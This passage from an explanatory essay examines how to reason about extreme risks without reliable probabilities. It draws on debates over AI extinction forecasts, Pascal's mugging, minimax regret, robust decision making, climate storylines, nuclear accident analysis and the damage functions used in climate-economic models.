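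Peer review has been hard to get as well. In *Publishing academic papers on transformative AI* (2025), the economist Jakub Growiec describes how journals rejected a paper on the economics of AI extinction, written with Klaus Prettner, seven times without review. When a journal did send it to referees, one objected that the probabilities were subjective and lacked empirical support. Growiec answers that nobody can measure how often superhuman AI causes human extinction, and that the main result doesn't depend on a particular probability, because in most circumstances even a very small chance of extinction justifies more spending to reduce it. One author's account of his own rejections is weak evidence of bias, but it is unreasonable for economists to ask for models of an unprecedented event and then reject them because the event has no data.

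People who reject these fears about AI also have a reasonable complaint. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) say they want to engage with critics who think their work will destroy the world, but can find no standard argument to answer. They have an interest in the outcome, since they published the essay through their own AI company, Mechanize. Carlsmith's premises come close to providing a standard argument, though plenty of people who fear AI would reject his numbers or his chain of reasoning.

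### Three ways to support a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They accept that people can make such estimates, and do not object to them as research or as a help to private decisions. But they argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them a justification, and that a forecaster's estimate of 10% is not one. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic, and argue that all three fail for AI extinction.

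The first way to estimate a risk is from past frequency. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, the reference class. Choosing the class is always partly a judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

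Theory can sometimes make up for missing experience, as with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. For AI, the unknowns are technical progress and how people govern it, and Narayanan and Kapoor know of no theory that covers them. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if they are right, we could not infer from this whether people would stay in control.

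What remains is personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions, spent months trying to persuade each other. They gave these probabilities that AI would cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
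| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid those who persuaded others. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found the kind of speculation anyone might offer, without quantitative models to support it.

Disagreement alone does not make the forecasts useless, though. The superforecasters' median of 0.38%, applied to 8 billion people, amounts to about 30 million expected deaths, which would justify a large effort. To reject that argument, Narayanan and Kapoor have to show that even this lower estimate may be far too high and that nobody could tell if it were.

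Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare risks. They try to show this with two imaginary forecasters. One always states the true probability. The other does the same but never goes below 1%. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, a standard way to grade forecasts, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to identify the better forecaster with 95% confidence.

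That conclusion is too strong. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels out, and roughly 100,000 questions are enough under the same scoring rule. If all the questions concern events with a true chance below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. An organiser could collect that many on bank failures or industrial accidents. The missing reference class is still a problem, because a good record on bank failures may be weak evidence of someone's judgement of AI.

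Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are biased upwards. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The scoring rule adds to this, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens can never recover. An uncertain forecaster does best to report the mean of their range, which a few high values can pull well above the median. But the mean is also the right figure for an expected loss, so this effect is not an error. Narayanan and Kapoor leave aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think whoever wants to restrict freedom carries the burden of proof. Weitzman put the burden on the other side because of the harm a mistake would do. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument from legitimacy is serious, but it applies more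 to bans and licences than to spending on research, and people endangered by someone else's AI system have not agreed to that danger either.

In the 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues unintended goals with disastrous results, as a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements in 2025 settled the question. More observation is unlikely to settle whether nuclear war will happen. The distinction is useful because research is more valuable when it can settle the question. But the risk is no smaller in the meantime, and waiting for research helps only if the answer arrives before the harm.

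### When a tiny probability decides everything

Suppose a health programme would certainly save 1,000 lives. Someone proposes to spend the money instead on preventing a disaster that has a one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 10 million billion people, most of them in future generations. The expected saving is 10,000 lives, ten times that of the health programme. If a sceptic cuts the probability by a factor of a thousand, the proposer can count a million times as many future people, and the expected saving will again be larger than the health programme's.

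Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). People commonly assign probabilities before seeing evidence by favouring hypotheses with short descriptions. But a short description can specify an enormous number, so adding a few symbols can make a hypothesis only slightly less likely while multiplying its stakes by a much larger factor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the idea into a story in *Pascal's mugging* (2009). As Russell (2022) retells it in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a stranger in a dark alley claims magical powers and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life for his wallet, and Pascal hands it over. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in the argument that extinction must be everyone's top priority because it would prevent every future life.

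Refusing to let tiny probabilities count has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that any theory of how to value risky options has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks a one-in-a-trillion chance of some vast lifespan, with immediate death otherwise, above a certain 100 more years of life. A timid theory recommends passing up arbitrarily large gains to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under any other theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

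Most arguments about AI are not Pascal's muggings, however. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry, also titled *Pascal's mugging*, points out that people misuse the term for cases where the stakes are high but the probability isn't tiny. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of AI extinction is about one in 260, and people insure their homes against less likely events. Even if the chance were one in a million, the expected deaths among people alive today would be 8,000, and AI extinction would compete with ordinary dangers for funds. The objection therefore works against someone who concedes that the chance is tiny and relies on the number of future lives at stake. A sceptic who wants to dismiss an estimate of 1% has to argue that the estimate is worthless.

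### Whether uncertainty means safety

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten replied to Cowen's March essay. The fallacy is to conclude that things will be fine because nobody can predict what will happen. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship 100 miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1% chance does not help, because the list can be made any length and the items need not be equally likely.

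Base rates conflict, so they do not support the argument either. None of about a hundred major inventions since the start of farming has killed everyone, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor, which suggests a risk near 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor reject all such estimates because of this difficulty, while Alexander concludes from it that a low estimate needs as much defence as a high one.

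The charge applies to part of Cowen's essay. Cowen called extinction a "distant possibility" without saying how distant, yet predicted that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad. An agnostic has no basis for that prediction. But the charge does not address his claim that every available course is uncertain, including a pause. That claim is about alternatives and does not assume that AI is safe. A commenter on *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk, AI* objects more narrowly that engineers can predict that a certain reactor design may melt down without knowing what nuclear power will do to society. Cowen treats these two questions as one, but the comparison is imperfect because reactor engineers have a tested theory and AI researchers have nothing as good.

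Alexander's own remedy has problems. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. By that rule, "AI will kill everyone", "AI will kill some people" and "AI will kill nobody" would each get 50%, which adds up to 150%. He puts the chance of extinction at 33% but does not derive the figure in the post. He is more convincing when he says that a person who can't prove something either way still needs a best guess.

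A planner who declines to estimate the chance of a loss still has to decide whether to guard against it. In the earlier example, a safeguard costs 0.5 and its only benefit is preventing a loss of 200, so it is worth buying if the chance of that loss is above 0.25%. A planner who makes no estimate and doesn't buy the safeguard acts just like one who believes the chance is lower than that. Judging whether the chance is above or below 0.25% is easier than estimating it, but this method fails if nobody knows whether the safeguard helps. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this true of AI restrictions, whose effects they see as uncertain in direction as well as size.

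Kapoor and Narayanan propose choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. They list early warning systems, compulsory incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more research on risks. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they do not rule out precaution but ask for stronger justification when a measure restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls advanced AI transformative and says that resilience, the capacity to absorb shocks, must become central to managing its risks.

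Most of this holds up without an estimate of the probability of extinction, as does the demand that forecasters explain their numbers before a government restricts anyone because of them. But Narayanan and Kapoor also cautiously recommend promoting competition and open AI models, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. That advice makes sense only if such a system is unlikely enough, or if governments would have time to change course. The 2024 essay also called for policies that help "even if the risk is negligible" and said that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader asked in the comments why, given the uncertainty, policies should not also have to help if the risk is high.

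## The case for planning against extremes without probabilities

A planner can test whether a plan would survive a disaster without knowing how likely the disaster is. Engineers, for example, can calculate whether a dyke would hold back a 4 m storm surge even if they do not know how often such surges occur. Some analysts therefore start with a plan, look for conditions in which it fails, and ask whether another plan would do better at an acceptable cost. They do not need to know how quickly probability falls as outcomes become more extreme, which Weitzman's approach requires, and they will consider extremes that nobody has modelled, unlike Cowen.

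### Three levels of flood protection

Suppose a city has to choose between light, medium and heavy flood protection. The costs in the table include construction and flood damage. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same case.

| Protection | Cost in moderate case | Cost in extreme case | Regret in moderate case | Regret in extreme case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
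| Light | 2 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Medium | 6 | 40 | 4 | 20 | 20 |
| Heavy | 15 | 20 | 13 | 0 | 13 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. To apply it, the city finds the cheapest option in each case and calculates how much more each of the others would cost. That extra cost is the option's regret in that case. The rule selects heavy protection because its largest regret is the 13 the city would waste if the extreme case never came.

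Kemp and colleagues think a simpler rule, which ranks policies only by their worst outcomes, is well suited to climate change. This rule also picks heavy protection here, since its worst cost, 20, is the lowest of the three. But it doesn't account for how the options compare in milder cases. If heavy protection cost 30 in the moderate case and 35 in the extreme one, the worst-outcome rule would still pick it, while minimax regret would pick medium protection.

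Neither rule uses a probability, but the city can work out which probabilities would justify its choice. If the extreme case has probability p, the expected cost is 2 + 98p for light protection, 6 + 34p for medium and 15 + 5p for heavy. Light protection is cheapest when p is below 6.25%, medium when p is between 6.25% and about 31%, and heavy when p is higher. If p is one in a thousand, heavy protection costs 15.0 on average and light protection costs 2.1. A city that could never recover from a loss of 100 might reasonably pay the difference, but the rule is expensive for a city that could absorb that loss.

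The thresholds also make disagreement about the probability easier to handle. Experts who disagree about whether the chance is 10% or 25% can still agree on medium protection. If their estimates run from 1% to 50%, the arithmetic does not settle the choice, but the city can then ask them whether the chance is above 6% and whether it is above 31%.

### Robust decision making

Real plans face many more than two cases. Robust decision making, a method for testing plans against a large number of simulated futures, grew out of arguments at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, about what computer models are for. When a British task force sailed for the Falkland Islands in April 1982, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues in combat simulation to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying their models offered insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered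 what insight was worth from a model whose predictions nobody trusted.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND later developed a method that runs an imperfect model thousands of times to find where a plan fails. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) lists water supply, energy and coastal protection among the method's current uses.

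The analysts agree with the decision-makers on the goals, the available measures, the uncertain factors and a model that connects them. They then run each candidate plan through the model under many combinations of assumptions. An algorithm searches the results for the few conditions that best separate the runs in which a plan meets its goals from those in which it fails. The decision-makers compare how the plans perform under those conditions. The analysts use the weaknesses they find to design better plans, and test those too.

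In 2000, David Robalino and Lempert used an early version to ask whether governments that want to cut greenhouse gas emissions should tax carbon, subsidise new technology, do both or do neither. Their model of how energy technologies spread had 30 uncertain inputs. They selected 1,611 combinations of these inputs that differed as much as possible but still reproduced the history of 1950 to 2000. Emissions in these futures differed by up to a factor of ten by the mid-twenty-first century.

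A tax, with or without subsidies, consistently beat the other two options. The tax alone did best if climate damage was small and new technologies faced few barriers. Otherwise the tax with subsidies did best, and it was only slightly worse where the tax alone won. Robalino and Lempert then used an algorithm to search for futures that would overturn this conclusion and found none.

But the algorithm could search only among futures that the model could produce. Robalino and Lempert kept the inputs within plausible ranges and did not let technologies spread faster than the fastest on record. A model with no equation for collapsing ice shelves will not produce a collapse even in thousands of runs, so robust decision making does not by itself recover the scenarios that a model omits.

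RAND researchers had also developed assumption-based planning, a method that needs no model, to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. Planners list the assumptions that must hold for the plan to succeed, and pick out those that could fail during the plan's lifetime. They then try to make those failures less likely, prepare a fallback, and choose signposts, which are events that would show an assumption is failing.

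Analysts usually call a plan robust if it performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, so a robust plan can still fail badly in a few, including the worst case. The share of futures in which it works also depends on how the analysts selected them. If they simply count the futures, they are in effect giving each one the same probability.

Many robust plans change as new information comes in. Suppose the city builds medium protection, watches for signs of the extreme case, and can keep its cost in that case to 22 by upgrading in time. The largest regret is 4, compared with 13 for heavy protection, and the plan has the lowest expected cost if the probability of the extreme case is between about 5% and 82%. The city can therefore choose this plan without knowing much about the probability, but it needs a reliable warning. If the warning comes too late, the cost is 40, as before.

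### Storylines and stress tests

Researchers can use storylines to include events that their models miss. In *Storylines*, Shepherd, Boyd and colleagues (2018) define a storyline as a physically consistent course of past events or of plausible future ones. They study what drives the events and whether those drivers are plausible, without giving the storyline a probability in advance.

One of their examples is a flood in the Swiss Alps in October 2011. A cold front brought heavy snow, and two days later a warm front arrived with a long, narrow band of very moist air. Rain and melting snow flooded two valleys and sent mud across roads and into a tunnel. Forecasters missed the event because their models did not capture a very local air circulation that greatly increased the rain on one side of a valley.

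To build a storyline of a future flood, researchers can keep this sequence of weather and change the parts that warming would affect. Warmer air would carry more moisture to the mountains. Such events would probably become rarer in autumn and more common in winter, when frozen ground absorbs less water but colder snow needs more heat before it melts. *Varieties of approaches to constructing Physical Climate Storylines* (Baldissera Pacchetti, Coulter and colleagues, 2024) reviews other ways of building storylines.

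Swiss planners could use the result to stress-test the higher dams and wider river bed they built after the flood. In a stress test, planners choose a severe case and a standard for passing, work out what would happen to the plan or institution, and fix whatever fails. On the upper Colorado River, researchers and water managers used three regional climate simulations to test a model of the water supply, with and without a legal measure for managing diversions. In the "hotter and drier" storyline, they also included dust on the snow, beetle infestations and forest fires, which can all change how much water reaches the river. But they chose storylines from within the range of existing climate models, so they did not learn how the system would cope with anything worse.

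Shepherd and colleagues also argue that people respond more readily to an event they can picture than to a statistic. Their evidence from New York is mixed. A 1995 report had warned that a hurricane could flood parts of the subway, and later studies simulated the flooding from specific storms. The city still opened a new station at South Ferry in 2009, at a cost of about $550 million, without substantial flood protection, and Hurricane Sandy flooded it in 2012. But the studies did lead to cheaper preparations. The transit authority knew which tunnels were likely to flood and removed signal equipment from them before the storm. Most of the subway was running again within a week, and Shepherd and colleagues suggest that recovery could otherwise have taken a month.

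Vivid scenarios can also mislead planners, because each detail that makes a scenario more convincing also makes that exact scenario less likely. Planners who are convinced by a scenario may prepare too narrowly for it.

### The IPCC's high-end sea-level storyline

Shepherd (2019) warns in *Storyline approach to the construction of regional climate change information* that climate scientists who concentrate on statements they can make with confidence avoid false alarms but may miss real dangers. The IPCC left accelerating ice flow out of its 2007 range. In its 2021 report, it tried to address this problem by presenting a storyline next to its main projections.

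The IPCC projected that global sea level would likely rise by 0.63 to 1.01 m between 1995–2014 and 2100 under very high emissions. For this range, it included only processes it could project with at least medium confidence. The summary for policymakers added that a rise approaching 2 m could not be ruled out, because of deep uncertainty about the ice sheets.

The storyline in the full IPCC chapter starts with strong warming. Surface meltwater and warmer seawater underneath break up Antarctica's floating ice shelves earlier than models project, perhaps including those of the Thwaites and Pine Island glaciers. Without the shelves, the ice behind them flows faster. Where the ground under the ice slopes down inland, the edge retreats into deeper water and loses ice more quickly. Exposed ice cliffs may also become too tall to support their own weight and collapse. In Greenland, changes in atmospheric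 circulation bring more summers of extreme melting.

Sea level could rise far above the likely range if one or two of the Antarctic processes reached the top of their plausible range, or if several of the storyline's processes reached moderate levels. The IPCC expects the processes' effects to combine because they all depend on how much the planet warms.

The IPCC took its numbers from one Antarctic model that includes collapsing ice cliffs and one expert elicitation, in which specialists gave structured probability estimates for the ice sheets.

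| Basis of projection, very high emissions | Median rise by 2100 | 17th to 83rd percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Processes with at least medium confidence | 0.77 m | 0.63 to 1.01 m |
| Model with collapsing ice cliffs | 0.99 m | 0.82 to 1.19 m |
| Expert elicitation | 1.01 m | 0.70 to 1.61 m |

Kopp and colleagues, some of whom wrote the sea-level chapter, explain that it reports a range from the lowest 17th percentile to the highest 83rd across such rival distributions instead of averaging them. The range widens when the methods disagree. The summary's main sea-level graph shows the top of the low-confidence range, about 1.6 m in 2100, as a dashed line above the likely ranges. The 95th percentile is 2.3 m.

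The storyline therefore still involves some probabilities. Its dashed line is a percentile of distributions in which the authors had low confidence, and they said they could not robustly quantify the chance of such a rise. But leaving the line out would also have misled readers. A comment on RealClimate (2021) notes that this uncertainty runs only upwards, so a range that omits it is too low at the top.

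Kopp and colleagues say the low-confidence figures went into the report's main graphs and tables because readers had overlooked earlier caveats. They do not yet know whether this will work. In the United States, a government task force lowered its highest sea-level scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 m because of the report, so publishing an extreme does not always make planners more pessimistic.

Planners can also use the storyline to decide what to monitor. The IPCC called Thwaites Glacier the ideal place to watch for early signs of faster sea-level rise. The glacier is retreating towards deeper bedrock, which the IPCC said it would reach in about 30 years at its present rate.

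Dutch planners already revise their severe case as evidence comes in. The national Delta Commission built a high-end projection by considering separately how each source of sea-level rise might develop under extreme warming. Other researchers later used a similar method and got a higher figure. The Delta Programme, which plans Dutch flood defences, then commissioned a study of what the higher figure would mean for the country's safety.

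### Fixed accidents and probabilities in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators require plants to withstand certain accidents regardless of how likely they are. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works. Regulators define a set of severe but credible "design basis accidents", such as a sudden break in a main cooling pipe. The plant passes only if the operator shows that fuel temperature and radiation would stay within fixed limits, even if the worst single failure of a safety system happened at the same time.

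Analysts also do probabilistic studies, which cover thousands of possible accidents. For each initial fault, they draw an event tree that branches according to whether each safety system works. They draw fault trees to trace the failure of a system back to combinations of broken parts and human errors. They use test results, operating records and expert judgement to estimate how often each path through the event tree would occur. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to do this systematically. It estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

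In 1978, a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The group praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but found that the study had "greatly understated" the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary.

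Two months later, a series of equipment failures and human errors caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Touzet and colleagues write that analysts who studied only fixed accidents had struggled to predict such a sequence, but that event trees suited it well. Afterwards, regulators and operators used probabilistic studies much more. Event trees could help engineers find weak points even though the overall probability was unreliable.

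The prescribed case was too mild at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. In 2002, its operator, TEPCO, assessed the plant against a tsunami of 5.7 m. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 m flooded the site and knocked out most of the emergency generators, and three reactors melted down. TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami there could reach 15.7 m, but it treated the figure as hypothetical and had not strengthened the plant against it.

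The height of an extreme tsunami at Fukushima had been calculated, but TEPCO was still waiting for better evidence that such a wave was realistic. Watertight rooms or backup generators on higher ground might have kept the cooling systems running, and TEPCO could have judged their value without an agreed probability for the wave.

### Who chooses the severe case

The city's decision about flood protection also depends on which severe case its planners choose. In the table, the costs in the moderate case stay at 2, 6 and 15, and only the severe case changes.

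| Severe case | Cost with light protection | Cost with medium protection | Cost with heavy protection | Choice under minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder | 40 | 15 | 17 | Medium |
| Original | 100 | 40 | 20 | Heavy |
| Overwhelming | 400 | 390 | 380 | Medium |

Medium protection is enough for the milder flood. In the overwhelming flood, heavy protection saves too little to justify its extra cost in the moderate case. Two planners who follow the same rule can therefore reach different answers if they choose different floods, just as two analysts can disagree if they cut off a fat tail at different points.

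Planners usually consider only plausible cases. But deciding that a case is implausible is a rough judgement of its probability, and planners may make it without writing down a number that others could check. If they don't limit themselves to plausible cases, their method is even more vulnerable to Pascal's mugging than expected value is, because a rule that considers only the worst outcome gives an outlandish threat its full weight, while an expected-value calculation reduces that weight when the probability is low.

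A protective measure may also have a severe worst case. Kemp and colleagues discuss spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Compared with unchecked warming, this could improve the median outcome but make the worst outcome more severe, because temperatures would rise very quickly if the spraying stopped. If planners omit that interruption from their scenarios, the worst-outcome rule may favour a policy they would otherwise reject.

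When an authority prescribes a case, organisations have a reason to prepare only for that case. British pandemic scenarios have the same problem. The Swiss civil protection office avoids relying on a single case by defining three storylines of increasing severity for each danger. Planners can also make a case more severe until the plan fails, and then ask whether that breaking point leaves enough margin. At Fukushima, this would have directed attention to a wave above 10 m, the ground level around the reactors that melted down. The test still covers only dangers that someone has thought of, so engineers who keep raising the water level will not discover a weakness unrelated to water.

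## What climate-economic models assume about severe warming

Planners can run a stress test without estimating average damage, but a government that taxes carbon needs that estimate to decide what preventing one tonne of emissions is worth. Economists usually calculate this value with an integrated assessment model. To run it, they must assume how much output the world would lose at each temperature the model can reach, including temperatures no economy has experienced.

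### From one tonne to a price

DICE is the most widely used of these models. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes its latest version, DICE-2023. The model projects the world economy in five-year steps. Labour, capital and productivity determine output, and output determines emissions, minus any that governments prevent. To price a tonne of carbon dioxide, an economist in effect runs the model twice, adding one tonne of emissions the second time, and compares the results.

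Part of the extra tonne stays in the air for centuries, while land and oceans absorb the rest. The more carbon people have already emitted, the smaller the share that land and oceans absorb. In a comparison of detailed carbon-cycle models, about 30% of a sudden release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon was still in the air after a century, but the share rose to about 70% for a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. DICE-2023 includes this effect and closely matches past carbon dioxide concentrations, but its results for very large releases differ widely from those of the detailed models.

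DICE-2023 calculates the warming from added greenhouse gas using a single climate sensitivity of 3 °C, the centre of the IPCC's range. Its damage function then calculates the loss as 0.3467% of output times the square of the temperature rise. The coefficient appears in Barrage and Nordhaus's 2023 working paper.

By the IPCC's central estimate, a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warm the planet by about 0.45 °C, so one tonne adds about 0.45 trillionths of a degree. At 2 °C of warming, the loss rises by about 1.4% of output per degree. In a world economy of $130 trillion a year, that is about $1.8 trillion per degree, so one tonne causes roughly 80 cents of damage a year. This damage continues for centuries, and the yearly amount rises as the economy grows and the planet warms.

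Economists calculate the social cost of carbon by using a discount rate to convert each year's damage into today's money, then adding up the results. Barrage and Nordhaus get $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020, using a discount rate that starts at 4.5% a year and then declines. A constant rate of 5% gives $32, 2% gives $176 and 1% gives $485. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (2022), which uses a newer model, reports a similar $185 at 2%, but models that agree this closely can still share the same omissions.

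If current policies continue, DICE-2023 projects 3.6 °C of warming by 2100 and a loss of 4.4% of output. The policy that best balances costs and benefits in the model still allows 2.6 °C.

### Two curves that separate above 3 °C

*Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) reports that the 2016 version of DICE puts the loss at 2.1% of income at 3 °C of warming and 8.5% at 6 °C, or 0.236% times the temperature squared. The function came from a survey of published studies. In *A Survey of Global Impacts of Climate Change*, Nordhaus and Moffat (2017) added 25% to the studies' damage estimates to account for damage the studies had left out. They also looked for a temperature at which losses jump and found no evidence of one in the estimates.

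Weitzman (2012), in *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages*, tried a steeper curve. He started from the quadratic function in the 2008 version of DICE, whose coefficient was almost the same, and added a term that is tiny at low temperatures and grows very fast near 6 °C. In his formula, the share of consumption that remains at T °C of warming is 1 / [1 + (T/20.46)² + (T/6.081)^6.754], where the last term is the one he added.

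| Warming | Loss in DICE-2016 | Loss in DICE-2023 | Loss in Weitzman's alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 3.1% | 3% |
| 4 °C | 3.8% | 5.5% | 9% |
| 6 °C | 8.5% | 12.5% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 34% | 50% | 99% |

Weitzman chose the losses himself, 50% at 6 °C and 99% at 12 °C, and fitted the curve through them. He had some physical grounds for these choices. A survey of 52 experts implied that at about 6 °C, roughly three of five large parts of the climate system, such as the Greenland ice sheet and the Amazon rainforest, would have passed a tipping point. At 11 to 12 °C, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours. But no one can derive the two loss figures from this evidence, and Weitzman acknowledged this, writing that "all damage functions are made up," especially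 for extreme situations.

The DICE-2023 and Weitzman damage curves nearly agree at 2 or 3 °C of warming, but even there the evidence is indirect, since economists are extrapolating from a past in which global temperature varied by only about 1 °C. Above 4 °C they have almost no evidence. The social cost of carbon depends on how steeply damage rises with temperature, and the two curves differ even more in steepness than in total losses. At 6 °C, one more degree costs about 4% of output in DICE-2023 and about 26% under Weitzman's function.

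He tested how much this matters when the damage is distant by placing all of it 150 years ahead and using a 6% interest rate, at which a dollar of future damage counts for about a hundredth of a cent today. With the quadratic function, greenhouse gases at 1,000 parts per million were hardly worse than at 400, but with the steeper function, future damage still had a large effect on the result. This did not depend on the infinite values of the dismal theorem, because the temperature distribution he used had a tail between thin and fat.

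Barrage and Nordhaus have since raised the estimated loss at 3 °C to 3.1%, slightly above Weitzman's figure. Published studies account for 1.6 points, a single study of tipping points for 1.0, and the modellers' own judgement about missing effects for 0.5. At 6 °C, their estimated loss is still only a quarter of his. They put a "warning label" on the function for large temperature increases because they fitted it to estimates for 1 to 4 °C. They consider that range adequate because their scenarios stay within it for the first 100 years. But those scenarios use a single, central value for climate sensitivity. If the true value is much higher, the world could reach temperatures the function is not suited to.

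### What the models leave out

According to Barrage and Nordhaus, the studies behind their damage function mostly omit extreme events, social unrest, biodiversity loss and ocean acidification. *Omitted Damages*, an inventory of gaps in the social cost of carbon, also lists rapid sea-level rise, methane from thawing permafrost, and money that adaptation diverts from research.

DICE also represents the climate with one number, the global average temperature, although individual hot days harm crops and people. Fillon (2025) estimated how economic growth responds to daily temperatures and found that damage in 2050 is about 25% higher when the calculation includes changes in each region's whole yearly range of temperatures. *The mortality cost of carbon* (2021) keeps DICE-2016's damage function but adds deaths caused by changes in temperature, which raises the cost of a tonne emitted in 2020 from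 $37 to $258.

In *The Structure of Economic Modeling of the Potential Impacts of Climate Change* (2013), the economist Nicholas Stern criticised how the models treat growth. Most of them assume that productivity keeps rising regardless of the climate, and that warming mainly removes a fraction of each year's output. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about seven times larger after a century, and losing 12.5% of that output would still leave it more than six times larger. If warming instead cut growth by 0.8 percentage points a year, output after a century would be less than half what it would have been without warming. Stern argued that severe warming could damage capital and productivity, and could cause mass migration and conflict, which the models ignored.

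In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), Pindyck called the models "close to useless" for policy because their damage functions had no basis in theory or data and could not represent a catastrophe. He considered the possibility of catastrophe the main reason to worry about emissions. He proposed asking experts how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how much output it would destroy, without asking them to specify its cause. He compared this to judging the risk of nuclear war during the Cold War. When he later surveyed economists and climate scientists, their answers implied a cost of $200 or more per tonne of emissions, but they disagreed widely. The estimate fell to between $80 and $100 when he left out extreme answers and kept only the more confident experts.

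This method makes the guesswork visible, but Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to forecasts of AI extinction also applies here, since nobody has a track record of predicting economic collapse at 6 °C.

James Rising and colleagues, in *The missing risks of climate change* (2022), group the risks that models omit by the reason for the omission. Some findings have not yet spread from one discipline to another. Some effects are hard to model because they vary too much between places or arise only when several risks interact. Others are too uncertain to measure or still unidentified. More data would help with some of these gaps, but analysts would still have to make explicit judgements about others.

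### Tipping points and global weather

DICE-2023's extra 1% for tipping points is based on *Economic impacts of tipping points in the climate system* (2021), in which Dietz, Rising and colleagues combined published models of eight tipping points in one integrated assessment model. The eight include thawing permafrost, methane from the seabed and the loss of the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Together they raised the social cost of carbon by about 25%, with a one in ten chance of more than doubling it.

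Dietz and his co-authors found that tipping points added a loss of about 1% of consumption at 3 °C and only 1.4% at 6 °C. Steve Keen, Timothy Lenton and colleagues objected in a 2022 letter that losses this small were inconsistent with the scientific literature on tipping points. Dietz and his co-authors replied that their figures were probably a lower bound, since nobody had modelled some of the tipping points or many of the ways they affect each other. DICE-2023 uses the 1% figure and assumes the loss grows with the square of temperature, so it reaches 4% at 6 °C. This is higher than the study's 1.4% only because of the shape of that curve.

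*Reconsidering the macroeconomic damage of severe warming* (Neal, Newell and Pitman, 2025) examines the role of trade. A country with a failed harvest can usually import food from countries that had a better year, but this works less well if many countries have bad weather at once. Most statistical studies use models that relate a country's economic growth only to its own weather. The paper re-estimates three such models on data from 169 countries, then adds global average temperature and rainfall. It projects how much lower world output would be in 2100 under a very high emissions scenario than under a low one.

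| Original model | Median loss with national weather only | Median loss with global weather added |
|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues (2021) | 4% | 19% |
| Kotz and colleagues (2024) | 11% | 40% |
| Burke and colleagues (2015) | 28% | 86% |

The first model projects the smallest losses, partly because it assumes that economies eventually adapt to any new climate. Neal and colleagues refitted DICE-2023's damage function to all three sets of results and found that the best policy limited warming to about 1.7 °C, compared with 2.7 °C when they used the original function.

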